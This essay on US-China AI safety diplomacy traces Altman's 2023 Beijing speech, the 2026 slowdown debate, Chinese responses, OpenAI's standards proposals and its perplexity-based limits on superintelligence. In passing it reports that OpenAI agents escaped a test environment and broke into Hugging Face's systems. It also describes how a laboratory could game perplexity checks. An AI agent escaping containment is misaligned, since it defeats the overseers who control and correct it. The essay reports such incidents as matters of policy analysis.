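Other Chinese critics emphasised financial motives. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, said Anthropic faced growing competition from cheaper Chinese open models and wanted to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, said a company gains political importance and a higher valuation if people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing, accused the leading companies of turning a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University said such barriers could arise because large companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests that would cripple a smaller rival.

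Global Times also compared the executives' words with their conduct. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company had recently agreed to spend vast sums on computing power, including $45 billion with one supplier, Nscale. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a new flagship model, earlier that month. The paper again quoted Wang Peng, who was much harsher than in 2023 and now called the dispute a fight for the power to set the rules of the global AI industry.

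Some of these points are strong, but they don't show that the safety concerns are false. A warning can be true even if executives profit from it, and each company has a reason to keep building until its rivals agree to stop. Amodei was also open about wanting a larger American lead, so the safety argument was not a pretext for it. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. An American lead is one answer, since a country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken, though this strategy may be bad for China.

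The American government also rejected the slowdown. President Trump said the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who argued that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China. This argument cannot be tested, because it treats opposite American policies as proof of the same motive. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also questioned the motives behind the proposal, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that serve itself.

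The critics also have interests at stake, because a slowdown would threaten the success of Chinese models. In the same article, the state-run Global Times boasted that these models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, a larger share than American models had.

The charge fits Altman's 2023 speech less well than it fits Amodei's essay. In Beijing, Altman asked for the same guardrails in every country and did not call for restrictions on China. OpenAI might still have gained from rules that raised costs for newcomers, but the rules he described would also have applied to OpenAI. His endorsement of Amodei's essay three years later made the Beijing appeal easier to dismiss.

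### Chinese worries about AI safety

*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry rejected the slowdown campaign as "fear-mongering". But the ministry did not reject international rules. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义* (2026), it called a day later for "true multilateralism" and said that a few countries or companies could not produce a workable solution on their own.

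A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s. In February 2025 several leading Chinese institutions, including BAAI, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its leading figures include Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who also spoke at the 2023 conference. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) judges that these experts appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks and want common international standards. It is less sure about the government, which probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions. The association mostly represented China abroad and did not test models.

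Chinese officials have since become more explicit. In September 2026 an internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had escaped a test environment. Xue told state media that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

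Officials differ in what they mean by safety. In a September essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). He also accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours. An American negotiator could agree far more easily with Xue about self-improving models than with Chen about rumours.

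Others in China oppose a slowdown for reasons mostly unrelated to American motives. Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

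Researchers at Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) worry that mutual distrust is spreading into AI safety work. After a Chinese government database classified a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a planted "backdoor", Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. But the centre also cites reports that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI helped contain an OpenAI agent that had escaped into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

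## Did Altman and OpenAI keep to the position he took in Beijing?

Altman still wants the United States to work with China on AI safety, and in September 2026 he went further than in Beijing by proposing an agreement between the two governments. But he and OpenAI have mostly dropped the idea that all countries would write the rules together on equal terms. Since 2024 they have usually asked for the United States to lead the rule-making, and for a time they described Chinese AI as a danger and said the United States and its allies had to outcompete China.

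### Competition with China in 2024 and 2025

In a Washington Post article of 25 July 2024, Altman wrote that either the United States and its allies would advance AI whose benefits spread widely, or authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen their own power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 as one reason to hurry. He wanted America to protect its AI better against theft, build far more data centres and power plants, clarify its rules on exports and foreign investment, and help create new international norms.

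The article conflicts with the Beijing speech over who would write those norms. In 2023 Altman wanted an inclusive process that produced the same guardrails everywhere. In 2024 one of his ideas was a fund to help countries expand their computing capacity if they committed to democratic rules for AI, which China's government was very unlikely to do. But he also wrote that America would have to engage with China and maintain a dialogue to set safety norms, and he again mentioned the IAEA as a possible model. The two texts are compatible if countries can compete to build the best AI while talking to each other about preventing a disaster.

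Altman was friendlier in February 2025, when he said in Paris that he would like to work with China. He was there for an international AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not. Altman's remark was consistent with his Beijing speech and went against the US government's position, but he was only expressing a wish, and he could have meant working together on business as easily as on safety research.

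A month later OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the administration's AI Action Plan. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", although the company is an offshoot of a private Chinese hedge fund, and argued that DeepSeek's success showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. OpenAI compared DeepSeek to Huawei and warned that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. It wanted Washington to sort countries into three tiers for exports, with China in the lowest. Countries in the top tier would ban Huawei's AI chips and any Chinese models that threatened users' privacy or security.

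This is close to Geoffrey Cain's argument that Chinese companies cannot refuse their government. It does not strictly contradict the Beijing speech, because Altman had not asked anyone to buy Chinese models or sell China chips. But the same reasoning applies to safety work, since if the Party can make DeepSeek tamper with a model, it can also make a Chinese laboratory falsify a safety test. Cooperation would then need checks that work even when a laboratory is lying, which is roughly what Altman had meant by trust built "in a verifiable way". OpenAI's submission was about winning and included no proposal for joint safety work with China.

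Altman seemed less convinced than his company that restrictions would work. In August 2025 he told reporters that he was worried about China's progress but doubted that export controls on chips could stop it, because China might build its own factories or find other workarounds.

### An agency that China could join

In May 2026 OpenAI again raised the idea of a global AI body similar to the IAEA. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters in Washington that America could use its lead in AI to create one, with countries "including China" potentially taking part, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He suggested starting from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, and linking it with the safety institutes other countries were creating.

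Altman developed the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July. He proposed "a US-led international forum" that would set safety standards and assess the capabilities and risks of AI impartially, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The forum would also restrain the laboratories, whose commercial rivalry could otherwise lead them to race unsafely. Countries and companies that joined and followed the rules would get access to the technology.

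That last condition resembles the bargain behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. It gives governments a reason to accept inspections, which Altman did not offer in his Beijing speech. But the incentive is weaker for China than for most countries, because China already has strong models of its own. If China joined and complied, OpenAI would also have to reconsider its block on Chinese users.

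### The one-page agreement

On 11 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi would win the Nobel Peace Prize together if they reached a deal on AI. He said a deal should be easy and would fit on one page.

Altman wanted the deal to address two fears. Each country fears that the other will get superintelligence first and become far more powerful, and that fear tempts both to take risks that could leave nobody in control of the AI. His agreement would set rules for development, testing and alignment monitoring "before anyone proceeds". Both countries, or an international body, would then have oversight to ensure that neither broke the rules or was "running away" with the technology, as Ma quotes him. Asked whether banning recursive self-improvement (AI that keeps upgrading itself) would be enough, he said probably not.

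This proposal is much more specific than anything he said in Beijing. It names the parties, covers training as well as use, and makes someone responsible for checking. It also goes beyond safety measures such as rules against losing control, because the new oversight to stop one country from getting far ahead would limit the lead either could gain. Countries can cooperate on safety while competing on capability, so most of what Altman and OpenAI said in 2024 and 2025 is compatible with the Beijing speech. But that distinction does not reconcile this proposal with OpenAI's 2025 call to protect America's lead, or with Altman's endorsement, within days of the interview, of Dario Amodei's essay, which called for widening that lead.

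The agreement would also be harder to write than Altman suggested. In November 2024 the two governments issued a statement, far shorter than a page, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it provides for no inspections. Rules that each side can check require a longer text. The New START treaty of 2010, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, came with a protocol of more than 100 pages on what to count and how to inspect it, and training runs are harder to count than missiles.

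Distrust need not rule out a deal, however. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident that the other is restrained too, and so proposes a pact with agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes. On that view, the oversight clause, which Altman described least, is the main part of his page.

### US-led standards and the Security Council

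OpenAI's written proposals that month were more cautious. Lehane (2026) did not mention China in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, but he called for compatible international standards on measuring capabilities, preserving human control and deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". He also wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory, partly because he thought the United States needed credible rules at home before it could lead abroad.

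On 21 September OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which has a section headed "The United States should lead". It proposed that CAISI and national industry bodies develop technical standards with the safety institutes of other countries. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists ten of those countries, including Australia, Kenya, India and Britain. China is not one of them, although BAAI and other Chinese institutions had set up a counterpart association in 2025. An earlier OpenAI newsletter, *Keeping America out in front on AI*, had described such cooperation as a way for "democracies and like-minded nations" to share their evaluations.

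The standards would cover how much AI research a company has automated, which automated work should trigger an immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. An OpenAI official told Curi that the company wanted to count incidents during testing as well as those involving released models (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, 2026). This matters because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test that July.

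But OpenAI also wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. Ten days earlier Altman had wanted the United States and China to agree on rules before anyone proceeded. A standard that a government can ignore will not restrain that country's laboratories, so it cannot reassure a rival. The standards are also weaker than the licensing scheme Altman had favoured before the Senate in May 2023.

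Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, at its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted quick reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments and technical experts. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

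The setting included China again, since it has a permanent seat on the council and a veto. But Altman said the most important decisions should be shaped "through democratic processes and by governments accountable to the people that they serve", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Few in the West would describe the Chinese government that way. In Beijing he had appealed to great powers without distinguishing between kinds of government.

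| | Beijing speech, June 2023 | One-page agreement, September 2026 | OpenAI's standards and UN address, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | All countries, with scientists taking the first step | The American and Chinese governments | CAISI, other countries' safety institutes and industry bodies |
| Who leads | Nobody in particular | The two presidents jointly | The United States |
| What others can check | That the development of more powerful AI is safe | Development, testing, alignment monitoring, and whether one country is pulling ahead | Capabilities, automated research, human oversight and incidents |
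| Who does the checking | Altman did not say | Both countries or an international body | Countries compare evidence, and each decides which standards to adopt |
| China's part | Its researchers contribute, and its government presumably helps write the rules | Equal partner | Not among the institutes listed |

The table shows two different plans from the same month. The one-page agreement is close to the Beijing speech in treating China as an equal, while the standards proposal is closer to the Washington Post article. The two plans could be combined if American-led institutes wrote the technical standards and the two governments then put them into a treaty. China would have a strong objection to that order, because it would be accepting rules that others had drafted. OpenAI did, however, write that the standards should not favour any country, and its head of national security policy, Sasha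 Baker, was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China. She called communication between the two countries a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

Altman also told the council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. ABC News noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models since first calling for a slower pace about a week earlier. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training and testing its most capable models that September after an agent escaped from a test environment. The releases do not disprove Altman's claim, because a company can slow its research and still sell what it has already built. But a foreign government could see the releases and not the pause.

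### What scientists and governments did

The International Dialogues on AI Safety came closest to the scientific exchange that Altman had suggested. They began in October 2023, four months after his speech, when Western and Chinese researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met at Ditchley Park in England. The researchers called on leading developers to devote at least a third of their AI research spending to safety.

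At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. In Venice that September they asked governments to fund research on verifying safety claims across borders, and they met again in Shanghai in July 2025. Zhang Hongjiang, who questioned Altman at the 2023 event, also signed the Beijing statement. This personal connection doesn't show that the speech led to the dialogues, and several of the scientists had been warning about AI independently.

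Governments moved more slowly. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The statement on nuclear weapons followed in November 2024, when the two presidents met in Peru.

The official talks then stopped until Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, American officials wanted a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate, and hoped for at least one dedicated round before Xi's visit. After many delays, the two sides instead fitted AI into a meeting on trade and other matters between Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, on the weekend before the summit.

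Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI, though it was the first since Geneva. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) mentions a possible hotline as part of the same outreach.

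The notification proposal resembles the incident reporting that OpenAI wanted, but Bessent and He discussed it before OpenAI published its standards paper, so the paper cannot have prompted it. Curi expected industry recommendations to heavily influence the American approach from then on. A notification channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Altman's agreement was meant to limit what each country builds, and the channel would not do that.

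Trump publicly ruled out such limits. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Xi's statement was closer to Altman's position than Trump's were, but it did not commit China to anything an inspector could check.

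Meanwhile, China launched its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg notes that the organization appeals to developing countries by promising to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. If OpenAI's coalition also takes shape, countries will have two sets of standards to choose from, and companies may be able to pick the more lenient one. The equal guardrails Altman proposed in Beijing would have prevented companies from doing this.

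The summit did not end the conflict over technology. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said the two countries share a risk but continue to compete. Cooperation is not easy even between American companies. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not conclude it.

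### Limits on superintelligence

Altman's latest proposal is aimed mainly at companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he published with the company's president, Greg Brockman, on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

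OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared, because otherwise cautious laboratories will fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's statement that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". The same worry about falling behind made global guardrails attractive in 2023, though it then applied to countries rather than laboratories. An agreement between laboratories has a practical advantage, since a few companies can agree on something while Trump is refusing to. But a pact that left out Chinese developers would not solve the problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

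Unlike the Beijing speech, the proposal includes a way to measure progress. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as unsure of the next word (or piece of a word) as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be. They also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, although in September Altman had suggested the two governments or an international body as overseers.

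Perplexity takes little computation to measure, but measuring it requires access to the model and agreement on the test text. A laboratory could lower its score by training on that text, or hide a dangerous model by reporting the score of a weaker one. Outsiders can score Chinese open-weight models themselves after release, but they would need OpenAI's help to score its closed models. However, the thresholds are supposed to apply before release, when only the developer has the model, so inspectors would need access to laboratories in both countries.
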